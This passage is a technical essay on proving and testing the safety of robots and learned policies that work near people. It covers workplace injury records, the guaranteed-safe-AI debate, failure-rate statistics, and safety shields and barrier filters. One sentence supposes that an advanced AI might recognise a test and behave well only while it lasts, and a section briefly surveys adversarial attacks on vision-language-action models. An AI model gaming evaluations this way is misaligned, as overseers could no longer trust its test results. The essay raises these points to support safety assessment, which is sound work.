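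Engineers can estimate some of these limits with reachset conformance checking, which the framework suggests for the robot's own motion errors. They record the real robot's movements and, where necessary, widen the range that the model predicts until it contains every measurement. A worn brake or a heavier part may still take the robot outside that range later.

### Which assumptions fail in practice

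Injury records give some evidence of how often different assumptions fail. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) reports 41 deaths, found by searching the written descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then reading the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved robots that were fixed in place rather than mobile, and 32 happened when a robot moving under its own power hit or caught the person.

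At least 24 of the 41 deaths, or 58.5%, happened during maintenance. The descriptions give the type of maintenance for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those 17 the work was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Layne didn't count how often someone had bypassed a safeguard.

Investigators examined a few deaths in more detail. In 1984, a worker entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power, and the robot's arm struck the worker. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes this as the first publicly documented death of its kind in the United States. In Nebraska, a robotic platform hit a worker after someone unintentionally tripped a light sensor. In Michigan, a moulding machine started its next cycle while a worker was on top of its robot looking for tools. In Washington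 State, a laser-guided forklift started moving again and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it.

Walking speed hardly matters in any of these cases, because the person was already within reach of a machine that still had power. A proof that the robot stops before an approaching person arrives doesn't cover someone already inside the machine, where the sensors may not reach, or a technician who has switched off a safeguard to find a fault. The assumptions that failed were that nobody was inside the machine when it moved, and that a stationary machine would not start moving.

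A learned policy could make the second of those mistakes easier. In the Nebraska case, a single light sensor set off the movement, and a worker who knew about the sensor could in principle have avoided triggering it. When a policy acts on camera images, pulling out a jammed box or just leaning into view might set the robot moving.

Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and "lockout", in which workers lock the power supply off so that nobody can restore power while they are inside. This works equally well for taught and learned robots, since neither can drive its motors without power. But a technician trying to find out why a learned robot keeps dropping boxes may need to watch it run with the power on.

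Non-fatal injuries also suggest a sensing problem. A system that tracks each person as one point on the floor would miss a hand inside a gripper. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) analysed severe-injury reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022, and identified 77 accidents involving robots. They recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect individual limbs, and measures to prevent finger amputations after contact.

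The largest set of injury claims comes from Ohio. For *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched the state's insurance records by keyword, and three reviewers read each of the 2,399 matches. They confirmed 1,076 claims as robot-related, 85% of which involved no more than seven days off work. In one case, a worker reached under an automated vehicle for its safety switch, and a wheel ran over the worker's hand.

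Many of these injuries were unrelated to distance or force limits. The robot was unpowered in 202 claims and powered in 522, and the evidence was unclear in the rest. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as a back strain from lifting robot parts. The robot was uncaged in 336 claims and caged in 150, but this comparison is weak because the reviewers couldn't classify more than half of the claims.

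Suresh and colleagues classed 75.7% of the claims as involving collaborative applications. That category included ordinary work such as welding and handling materials, and the records begin years before force-limited arms were common, so the figure doesn't mean that such arms caused three quarters of the injuries. Claims fell by 51% over the period, and the researchers suggest that newer safety standards may have helped. But they couldn't calculate injury rates because they had no reliable employee counts for many firms, so other changes in Ohio's factories might explain the fall.

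Even the number of robot-related deaths depends on the definition. *NIOSH Creates Robotics Research Center* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2017) reports that researchers at NIOSH, the American institute for occupational safety, identified 61 between 1992 and 2015. Layne, also at NIOSH, later found only 41 over a longer period. He believes his count is too low, partly because his keywords left out terms such as "manipulator". Washington State investigators also find robot cases by keyword, and CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* calls for a standard classification.

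Injury records leave out harmless failures, which is a more serious gap for judging sensors. If a camera misses a worker a hundred times and the arm is elsewhere each time, nobody files a claim. The records also don't count the hours people spend near robots, so nobody can calculate a risk per hour from them. Most of the deaths in Layne's study appear to involve traditional industrial robots. The Ohio claims end in 2020 and the severe injury reports in 2022, before companies put many learned policies or humanoids into factories.

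### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

AI safety researchers disagree about whether anyone can model the physical world well enough to make such proofs useful. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model.

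The distance rule is a small example of this design. Its world model consists of the robot's braking, the sensor's delay and the ways people might move, and its specification is the inequality about distance. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to include two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can assign a probability to some events, such as the failure of a relay. For others, such as a person's next movement, they know only the range of possibilities.

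The best argument for the proposal is that a proof covers every input in the model, so it doesn't depend on testers outwitting an attacker or the AI system itself. Tests can miss a dangerous input that a determined attacker later finds, and an advanced AI system might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. This argument is weaker in a factory, where people usually try to avoid injury, though an intruder could still try to manipulate a robot's camera images.

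*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the proposal's supporters, attributes the two most substantive critiques to Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Their main objection is that a proof applies to symbols and not to the world. Engineers who formally verified computer systems for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars could show that the design was free of certain errors, but they couldn't prove that the spacecraft would land. No carmaker has a proof that its self-driving cars won't crash, although carmakers would profit enormously from one.

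Critics also doubt that anyone can model the dangers that matter most. One proposal is to prove that a machine that makes DNA won't produce anything harmful. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but doesn't regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

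Martinez Suñe replies that the critics attack a stronger claim than the paper makes. The specification can include probabilities, so the aim is to limit the risk rather than achieve a failure rate of zero. This addresses the objection about perfection but not the one about models, because the accuracy of a calculated probability depends on the accuracy of the model. If the model of a robot cell omits the trolley, the risk estimate won't account for it.

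Supporters can also point out that a model doesn't have to be accurate to be safe, as long as it is an over-approximation. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, calls it "risible" to think such over-approximations could be both correct and useful. The critic approves of monitoring AI systems while they run, but considers it pointless for anyone who believes they have a guarantee. Another commenter asks how anyone could construct an over-approximation of human psychology. A more sympathetic commenter thinks parts of the plan are worth saving, especially using AI to improve software security.

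Robots that share space with people are a much easier case than DNA or psychology. The distance rule doesn't depend on what a worker wants, because a circle whose radius grows by 1.6 metres every second contains everywhere a walking person could reach. The circle is also small enough to be useful, since robots already work under this rule. The comment about monitoring is less convincing here too, because a proof that depends on a walking speed gives engineers a good reason to measure how fast people move and to stop the robot early when someone starts to run.

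The critics' objection is much stronger for cameras. Researchers have verified small robot controllers, including one in the FEARL experiments that receives range readings. For human movement, engineers can overestimate the set of possible movements and still use it. Nobody knows how to specify the equivalent set for images, which would have to contain every picture a camera might take of a person but few pictures of an empty room.

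## How much testing could show

Even if developers can't describe every image of a person, they can put people in front of the robot's camera and count how often it misses them. If the robot runs long enough without a dangerous failure, a statistician can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. A stopping system needs millions of hours of such testing, and the result holds only while the robot, the site and the people stay as they were during the test.

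### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails dangerously λ times per hour on average, at a constant rate and with each failure independent of the last. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). A robot with a high failure rate is unlikely to survive a long test, so a tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline rate is:

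e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If a robot runs for n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour, a result known as the rule of three. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that.

Performance level d allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, so a tester needs about 3 million hours without one:

| Failure rate to support | Failure-free hours | One robot, day and night | 500 robots, day and night |
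|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 2.5 days |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 | 34 years | 25 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 342 years | 250 days |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million | 3,422 years | 6.8 years |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) also gives 3 million hours of testing without a failure as the amount needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour. For 99% confidence, it gives 4.6 million hours. A single failure during the test raises the 95% figure to about 4.7 million.

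Even if none of Agility's robots failed dangerously in their 65,000 hours of operation, the upper bound on their rate of dangerous failures would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 46 times the limit for level d. The hours also have to include time around people, because even a year of watching an empty room hardly tests a detector.

When a test consists of separate attempts, the probability of n clean attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate per attempt. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper confidence bound on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n). In the FEARL experiment, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 attempts with a shielded robot, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 15%.

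The same attempts are better evidence that the shield helps. Without it, the robot collided in 5 of 18 attempts. If the shield made no difference, a difference at least that large would occur only about 5% of the time. Showing that one robot is safer than another usually takes far fewer trials than showing that either is safe enough.

Pooled results can hide a high failure rate in one condition. The 100 clean collisions in the SARA shield test give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate for the whole mixture of tools and body regions. But each combination of tool and body region had only five collisions, so the bound for any one combination is 45%.

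### The argument from software reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take 10¹⁰ hours on average, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

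They also examined whether fixing faults during the test would shorten it. Reliability growth models predict the reliability of the repaired program from the faults found so far. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the aircraft target, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

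Level d is a much easier target. If the same trend held and each robot made ten decisions per second, 17 repairs would be enough, and the last fault would take about 70 years to appear on one robot or 51 days on 500. Butler and Finelli's argument therefore doesn't rule out statistical evidence for a large fleet. But extrapolating the trend is dangerous, because it comes from only six measurements, at failure rates millions of times higher than the target.

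Testing improves a program more slowly as it continues, because the faults that cause failures most often appear first and removing later ones helps less (Littlewood and Strigini, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, 1993). In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

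They also asked what somebody with no prior opinion should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. On their assumptions, the probability of surviving another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000 hours. An assessor who wants more confidence needs other evidence, such as a simple design or long experience with similar products. Strong evidence of that kind is scarce for learned policies.

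In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the two researchers still considered their basic message valid. They said that the limit on what tests can show depends on the system and the available evidence, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the doubt now concerned the simulator and the program that decides whether each answer is correct. Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

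Another answer uses the system's structure. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a suitable architecture reduces the assessor's calculation to simple arithmetic. In the two-channel version, one channel is complex and the other is simple enough that it might contain no faults. Suppose tests show that the complex channel fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and the assessor judges that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the simple channel contains any fault. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most one in a million, provided that the doubts about the two channels are unrelated. Neither of the one-in-1,000 figures requires millions of tests, but the one for the simple channel is a judgement about its design.

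### What 270 million miles can show

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at the think tank RAND, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. The American average was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating such a death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

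In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, Bishop (2016) replied that crashes might be a better measure than deaths, because seat belts and air bags will still keep many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. Counting breaches of the distance rule instead of injuries has the same advantage for robots.

Ten years later, Waymo has almost reached Kalra and Paddock's total of 275 million miles. It reports more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers. But *Data*, a report from a Tucson news site, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car struck him. The rule counts this death whoever was at fault, and one death raises the required distance to about 435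 million miles.

The evidence on ordinary crashes is stronger and partly independent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

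The public has therefore learned a lot about Waymo from test driving, but mostly after the cars were carrying passengers. Developers had also tested with trained drivers who could take over. A robot company can do something similar by running a learned person detector alongside a certified scanner. Each time the scanner stops the arm for somebody the detector missed, the company records a failure and nobody gets hurt. The company still has to check for people that both missed.

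### What restarts the count

Ladkin and Littlewood say these calculations are valid only if the testers detect every failure and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. They show why a similar distribution isn't enough with an example of software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the old records but occasionally occurs at a new customer's site, the software will fail there despite having no recorded failures.

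Retraining a policy changes its learned numbers, so tests of the old version don't directly cover the new one. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update to a self-driving car potentially invalidates earlier experience. A robot company that updates its policy every month would need about 4,100 robots running day and night to collect 3 million hours on each version. Experience with the old version is still useful if engineers can show that the change was small, but a small change to a network's numbers can greatly change its output for some inputs.

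Moving a robot to a new site can matter just as much. A detector that misses people kneeling in dark coats will probably pass a 3-million-hour test in a factory where someone kneels in a dark coat once every 10 million hours. In a factory where someone does so once every 40 hours, the same detector fails 250,000 times as often.

People also behave differently as they get used to a robot. Workers who kept their distance in the first week may later reach past a moving arm because it has always stopped for them. If they approach it 40 times an hour instead of 10, the detector will miss four times as many approaches per hour, even if its miss rate stays the same. They may also approach in ways that nobody tried during the test.

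### Simulating rare events

A thousand computers, each simulating a robot cell at ten times normal speed, could cover 3 million hours in 12.5 days. Rare-event simulation reduces the work further by concentrating on runs that come close to a failure.

In a method called splitting, the simulator saves each run in which the robot gets unusually close to a person, then restarts many copies from that point. Suppose a breach has a probability of one in a million, and engineers divide the approach to it into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance of leading to the next. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 6,000 in total, splitting would ideally estimate the probability to within about 23% (one standard error). Ordinary simulation would need about 18.5 million runs for the same precision.

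Splitting works when danger builds up gradually, as when a person walks closer or a brake weakens. A network's failure to recognise someone may happen without any such build-up. Littlewood and Strigini observed that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of a measurable stress. If a detector works perfectly until a worker turns sideways, there is no intermediate stage that the simulator can use to approach the failure.

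Testers can also stage rare situations and correct for how rarely they occur. If one approach in 100,000 involves a crouching person, 3,000 staged approaches without a miss show that crouching adds at most about one miss per 100 million approaches. Without staging, testers would need about 300 million approaches to see 3,000 crouching people. But the calculation depends on knowing how often people crouch, and it doesn't cover ordinary approaches, which need separate evidence.

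Both methods also depend on the simulator. The unshielded FEARL policy broke its safety rules in 1.3% of simulated attempts. If the real robot had collided at that rate, the probability of five or more collisions in 18 attempts would have been about three in a million. The researchers had removed the policy's overhead view of the room for the real test, which may explain part of the difference. An engineer who relied on the simulated rate would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about 20.

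### Searching for failures

A tester can search for the worst situations instead of sampling typical ones. An optimisation program varies the lighting, the person's path or the wording of the instruction, and keeps the changes that bring the robot closest to breaking a safety rule. Li and colleagues survey attacks that deliberately find such weaknesses in vision-language-action models, including printed patterns that mislead the robot's vision and inputs that make it freeze.

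In an afternoon, a deliberate search can find a failure that would take years to occur by chance. Developers can then retrain the policy or add a safeguard. But the number of failures found isn't a failure rate, because the search doesn't test situations in the proportions in which they occur in the factory. A search may find nothing because the robot is safe or because the search was poor.

A fix also needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could increase the failure rate. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without a resulting failure. The risk is a particular problem with a neural network, because retraining it on kneeling people can change how it responds to standing people.

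### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin for the next prediction. Suppose a program predicts where a worker's hand will be in 0.55 seconds, the time the arm in the worked example takes to react and stop from 1 m/s. Engineers record the errors of 99 predictions and sort them from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same population, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th recorded error.

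If that error is 0.20 m, and the program predicts that the worker will stay at the bench, the robot could allow 0.20 m for the worker's movement instead of 0.88 m. The required distance would fall from 1.48 m to 0.80 m. The method works with any prediction program, however complicated, and needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed.

Conformal prediction needs less data because it accepts more failures. At ten approaches an hour, a 5% failure rate could mean that the margin is too small about once every two hours. To reduce the chance to one in ten million per approach, engineers would need about ten million recorded approaches, which would take a million hours to collect, because conformal prediction can't provide evidence about events too rare to appear in the sample.

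The 95% is also an average over everybody. If new employees make up 4% of the approaches, the margin could be too small in every one of those approaches and the guarantee would still hold. And once the robot works closer to people, they may move differently than they did when the engineers recorded the errors.

### Testing vision-language-action models

Published robot trials are often so small that the uncertainty matters more than the reported rate. The real FEARL robot succeeded in 11 of 18 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 83% for its success rate. The motor line had 2 failures in 324 operations, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1.9% on its failure rate.

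The strength of the evidence from testing depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of decisions within them. A robot that makes four decisions per second makes 240 in a minute, but one early mistake can spoil all the later ones. Li and colleagues note that errors compound over long tasks. If each step had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, a task of 1,000 steps would go wrong about 63% of the time.

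Selective reporting can make an unsafe policy look safe. A policy that collides in 10% of attempts has a 15% chance of completing 18 attempts without a collision. If a laboratory tests five such policies and reports only the best, it has a 56% chance of finding at least one with no collisions. Testers can avoid this by fixing the number of attempts, the starting positions and the instructions in advance, and by reporting every policy they tried.

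They also have to decide which tasks and instructions are representative, because an integrator can learn little about how a model handles knives from a narrow interval for putting cups away. Li and colleagues list standardised evaluation as an open problem and say that safety benchmarks haven't kept pace with what the models can do.

### What a test can find that a proof can't

A test examines the machine itself, including the parts that nobody thought to model. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it didn't depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. A proof based on the developer's description would have contained the same mistake.

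This is why standards require tests of things such as collision force and response time, even where a formula exists. When a designer uses the longest of ten measured response times, the next measurement has a one-in-eleven chance of being longer, by the reasoning behind conformal prediction. That is acceptable for a brake, because its stopping times usually vary little and get worse gradually. A modest extra margin covers the difference, but no margin makes up for a detector that misses somebody completely.

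## Filters that override a learned agent

A large learned policy is so hard to verify or test that engineers usually don't try to prove that it meets the specification. They put a much smaller program between the policy and the motors, where it can override any action, and prove that this program keeps the robot within the specification whatever the policy outputs.

### One cycle of a shield

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) describes such a program, called a shield, for a six-joint robot arm on a table where a person is working. The agent controlling the arm learned by trial and error and chooses a new target position for the joints every 0.2 seconds. A hand moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m in that time, so the shield checks the arm's movement more often, 250 times a second.

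In each cycle of 4 milliseconds, the shield does the following:

1. It plans a movement towards the agent's latest target and takes the first 4 milliseconds of it.
2. It adds a complete braking manoeuvre, which slows the arm along the same path until it stands still.
3. It calculates all the space that the arm could occupy during this combined movement, and all the space that the person's body could reach in the same time.
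4. If the two spaces don't meet before the arm stops, the arm carries out the 4-millisecond step. If they do meet, the arm runs the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

To make the third step fast, the shield encloses each part of the robot's arm and the person's body in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap if the shortest distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii. The person's capsules grow by 2 m for every second the shield looks ahead, because the researchers assume that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. A check takes half a millisecond on average on a laptop.

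The joints turn at up to 2 rad/s, and the braking manoeuvre slows them at up to 10 rad/s², so the arm stops in a little over 0.2 seconds. The shield must therefore keep about 0.4 m free around a hand, plus an allowance for measurement error.

### Why the check is enough

The proof shows by induction that the arm is always either standing still or has a verified braking manoeuvre it can begin at once. This is true at the start, and if it is true in one cycle, it is also true in the next.

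The arm starts from a standstill, so the statement is true in the first cycle. Suppose it is true in some cycle. If the new movement passes the check, the arm takes one step in which it can't touch anyone, and the shield has already verified a braking manoeuvre from the end of that step. If the new movement fails, the arm follows the old braking manoeuvre, which the shield has verified all the way to standstill. In both cases the statement is true in the next cycle, so it is true in every cycle.

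The old manoeuvre remains valid because the shield calculated all the space the person could reach before the arm stopped. However the person has moved since then, they are still inside that space.

The proof holds for any agent, even one that chooses its targets at random, so developers can retrain the agent without repeating the proof. But the proof requires a safe state, in which the robot can stay indefinitely. For this arm, the safe state is a full stop, which counts as safe even if somebody then walks into the arm.

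Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, using a recording of a person walking up to the table and working with a wrench. An agent without the shield caused a dangerous collision in about 20% of attempts. The shielded agent caused none, and both reached their target about 65% of the time. In a second test, the person stood on the direct route to the target. The shielded agent learned to go around them, but the unshielded agent never did, probably because each collision ended the attempt.

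The simulation had no camera that could overlook somebody, so the absence of collisions supports the program but not its assumptions about sensing.

### SARA shield: sorting contacts before limiting them

The 2022 shield forbids all contact with a moving arm. Its successor, SARA shield, allows contact that is gentle enough. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* describes how it keeps the same cycle but accepts a movement if one of these conditions is true for every part of the arm and body at every moment:

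- The two can't touch.
- They can touch, but the arm can't clamp the body part, and the arm's energy is below the limit for free contact.
- The arm might clamp the body part, and its energy is below the limit for clamping.

The program treats a possible contact as clamping until it can rule that out. A body part can get clamped between the arm and a fixed object, or between two parts of the arm. This can't happen if the body part can't reach both surfaces, if the gap between them stays wider than the body part, or if every point on the arm part involved is moving away from the other surface. The program has to check every point, not just the nearest, because one end of a turning arm can move away from a table while the other end swings towards it.

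A gap too wide to trap one hand may trap two hands lying on top of each other. The program therefore combines body parts that might touch into a single part, adds up their thicknesses and applies the lowest of their limits.

The energy limits, in joules, depend on the shape of the tool:

| Tool | Hand, clamped | Hand, free | Chest, clamped | Chest, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.49 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
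| Wedge | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Pointed corner | 0.02 | 0.375 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Thin sheet | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The arm in the experiments had an effective mass of about 4.3 kg at the point of contact. With a pointed tool near a hand, these limits allow it to move at up to about 0.10 m/s if it might clamp the hand and 0.42 m/s if it can't.

### What the SARA experiments found

Six people each spent three minutes on each of five tasks, such as stacking blocks, driving screws and assembling a robot module. The researchers recorded their movements while the arm stood still. They then replayed the 30 recordings next to a simulated arm that moved back and forth between two points on the table, and measured how much of its planned movement it completed under different safety methods. With a blunt tool, the averages were:

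| Method | Movement completed |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| 2022 shield: stop before any contact | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

On a real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7% of the movement, compared with 55.9% for the 2022 method. How much a filter slows the robot therefore depends heavily on how precisely it calculates the danger. The arm always followed a fixed path, so the experiments don't show how well a learned policy works when the filter interrupts it.

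The energy limits alone don't easily explain why sorting the contacts raised the figure from 82.3% to 92.6% with a blunt tool, since the blunt limits are the same for free and clamped contact. The rule for combined body parts may account for the difference. If the program treats every contact as clamping, it has to apply the lowest limit in the group much more often.

The researchers also drove the arm into a pendulum 145 times and used the height of the pendulum's swing to calculate how much energy it had received. The energy never exceeded the limit they had set, which ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 J. At higher speeds it was far below the limit. The researchers suspect this is because their calculation assumed perfectly elastic collisions and the real ones weren't. If so, some energy was lost in the impact, and the arm had more than the calculation shows. The test also didn't reach the 2.0 J that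 the shield allows for a wedge and a free hand.

### What SARA shield takes for granted

SARA shield relies on the assumptions about people, sensors and surroundings described earlier, including that no part of the body approaches the arm faster than 1.6 m/s. Thumm and Althoff assumed 2 m/s and cited the same edition of ISO 13855. At the lower speed, the space a person could reach during a 0.2-second stop extends 8 cm less far.

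The remaining assumptions concern the robot and its load:

- The arm follows its planned movement with a known maximum error. The 2022 shield assumed that it followed the plan exactly.
- The program knows the mass of everything that moves. If the arm picks up an unrecorded 2 kg part, its effective mass could rise from 4.3 to 6.3 kg, which would increase its energy at the same speed by almost half.
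- The arm is rigid. A flexible joint can store energy that the formula leaves out.
- Somebody has entered the most dangerous shape at the end of the arm.
- Another system ends a sustained press. The shield limits only the initial impact, so the arm also needs a reaction that releases somebody it has trapped.

A learned policy can break the assumptions about the tool and the load by picking up something else. An integrator could guard against this by always assuming a pointed tool and the heaviest possible load, but the arm would then have to move somewhat more slowly near surfaces where it could trap someone.

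### Control barrier functions

A shield either accepts a movement or brakes. A control barrier function lets a filter make smaller corrections. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The filter allows only commands that satisfy:

dh/dt ≥ −γh

The safety margin may shrink no faster than γ times the margin that remains. The constant γ sets how late the filter intervenes. Parma and colleagues used 9.65 per second. With half a metre of margin, the margin may shrink at up to 4.8 m/s, which hardly restricts the robot. With 10 cm left, the limit is 0.97 m/s, and with 1 cm left, it is 0.1 m/s.

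If the condition always holds, the margin after t seconds is at least:

h(t) ≥ h(0) × e^(−γt)

The right-hand side gets smaller but never reaches zero, so a robot that starts in the safe region stays there. Of the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the controller's command. A computer can solve this problem hundreds of times a second.

Everything depends on the choice of h. If h were simply the present distance minus a minimum, the arm could arrive at the edge too fast to stop. Parma and colleagues therefore predict the smallest distance that would occur if the arm had to make an emergency stop now:

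h = d_min − C

Here C is the 0.25 m allowance from the worked example. To find d_min, the program uses that example's reaction time and braking, but assumes that the person continues with their measured speed and acceleration. The distance can be smallest at the start, at the end, or at a moment in between when the robot and the person are moving at the same speed in the same direction. The program compares the distances at these moments and uses the smallest.

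### The test against the industrial speed limit

The 15,000-second simulation described earlier compared the industrial speed limit with two such filters. The researchers filtered commands from a conventional controller, not a learned one, but the condition doesn't depend on where a command comes from.

| Method | Laps | Path points reached | Average distance from path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial speed limit | 41 | 100% | Cannot leave it |
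| Filter that may leave the path freely | 994 | 62.9% | 3.8 cm |
| Filter with a limit on leaving the path | 789 | 92.9% | 1.4 cm |

The filter with the most laps, 994, missed more than a third of the points on its path, so its lap count overstates how much work it did. Multiplying each filter's laps by the share of points it reached gives about 625 laps' worth of points for this filter and 733 for the other. The free filter's evasive movements also took the arm into the operator's workspace, and in a real cell they could drive it into a fixture.

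The industrial speed limit did badly partly because it had to assume that the person would keep walking at 1.6 m/s. The filters instead used the person's measured motion, which is the weak point in the claim that they comply with ISO 10218.

Suppose a person 1.2 m from the arm is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s but slowing down at 2 m/s², while the arm approaches at 1 m/s. The arm needs 0.55 seconds to stop and travels 0.35 m in that time. If the person keeps slowing at the same rate, they cover 0.58 m, which leaves a gap of 0.27 m, just above the allowance. The filter counts this as safe, while the industrial rule would limit the arm to 0.75 m/s. If the person instead stops slowing down at the start of those 0.55 seconds and keeps walking at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.88 m and reach the arm just before it stops.

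Parma and colleagues argue that the allowance absorbs such errors and that their program updates its prediction 500 times a second. But a new prediction can't shorten a stop that takes 0.55 seconds. A person who starts walking from a standstill, accelerating at 1.6 m/s², covers 0.24 m in that time. This ordinary movement would use up almost all of the allowance, which also has to cover reaching and measurement errors.

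In their physical test, the arm kept moving towards the person after h had become negative, because h had fallen faster than the arm could reverse. The researchers call this potentially hazardous and suggest a larger allowance, C. Covering a sudden change of 4 m/s² in the person's acceleration would require increasing C by 0.6 m, which would lose much of the speed gained.

In 0.0004% of cycles, the program also failed to find a command in time and repeated the previous one. At 500 cycles a second, that is about seven times an hour. Few of these failures are likely to be dangerous, but a safety case would have to show that.

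The mathematics guarantees safety if the person's acceleration stays as measured and the arm can always carry out the required correction. Neither assumption always held in the test, so the study doesn't prove that the arm obeys the distance rule when people move unpredictably. A filter that used the same condition with the worst acceleration a person might produce would have a much stronger proof.

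### Filters with a proof for vision-language-action models

A barrier function needs the position and shape of each obstacle, but a vision-language-action model receives only images and an instruction. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses several other networks to help estimate the obstacle's position and shape. One names the object in the image most likely to be in the robot's way, such as a red milk carton. Another locates that object in the image, and depth cameras convert the area into a cloud of points. Software then discards the farthest 20% of the points as probable errors and fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains the largest remaining cluster. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and a barrier function keeps the two apart.

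The researchers prove that the gripper will never hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose the real objects. They tested the filter in 1,600 simulated attempts with the model π0.5. The share of attempts without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot knocked things over less often. But the robot still collided in 31% of attempts, or 22% when the researchers restricted it to movements without rotation.

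These collisions happened when the theorem's conditions were false, so they don't contradict it. Hu and colleagues blame wrongly identified obstacles, inaccurate positions and discarded points. If the discarded points, which are the farthest 20%, include the handle of a jug, the ellipsoid may not enclose the whole jug. The filter also protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit something. The obstacles were household objects, which don't move towards the robot as a person might.

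Newer filters address some of these limits. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends filtering to cover several parts of the arm and moving hazards. It notes that a geometric filter is "only as current as its hazard estimate". If the estimate of a walking person's position is 0.2 seconds old, the person may be 0.32 m closer than the filter assumes.

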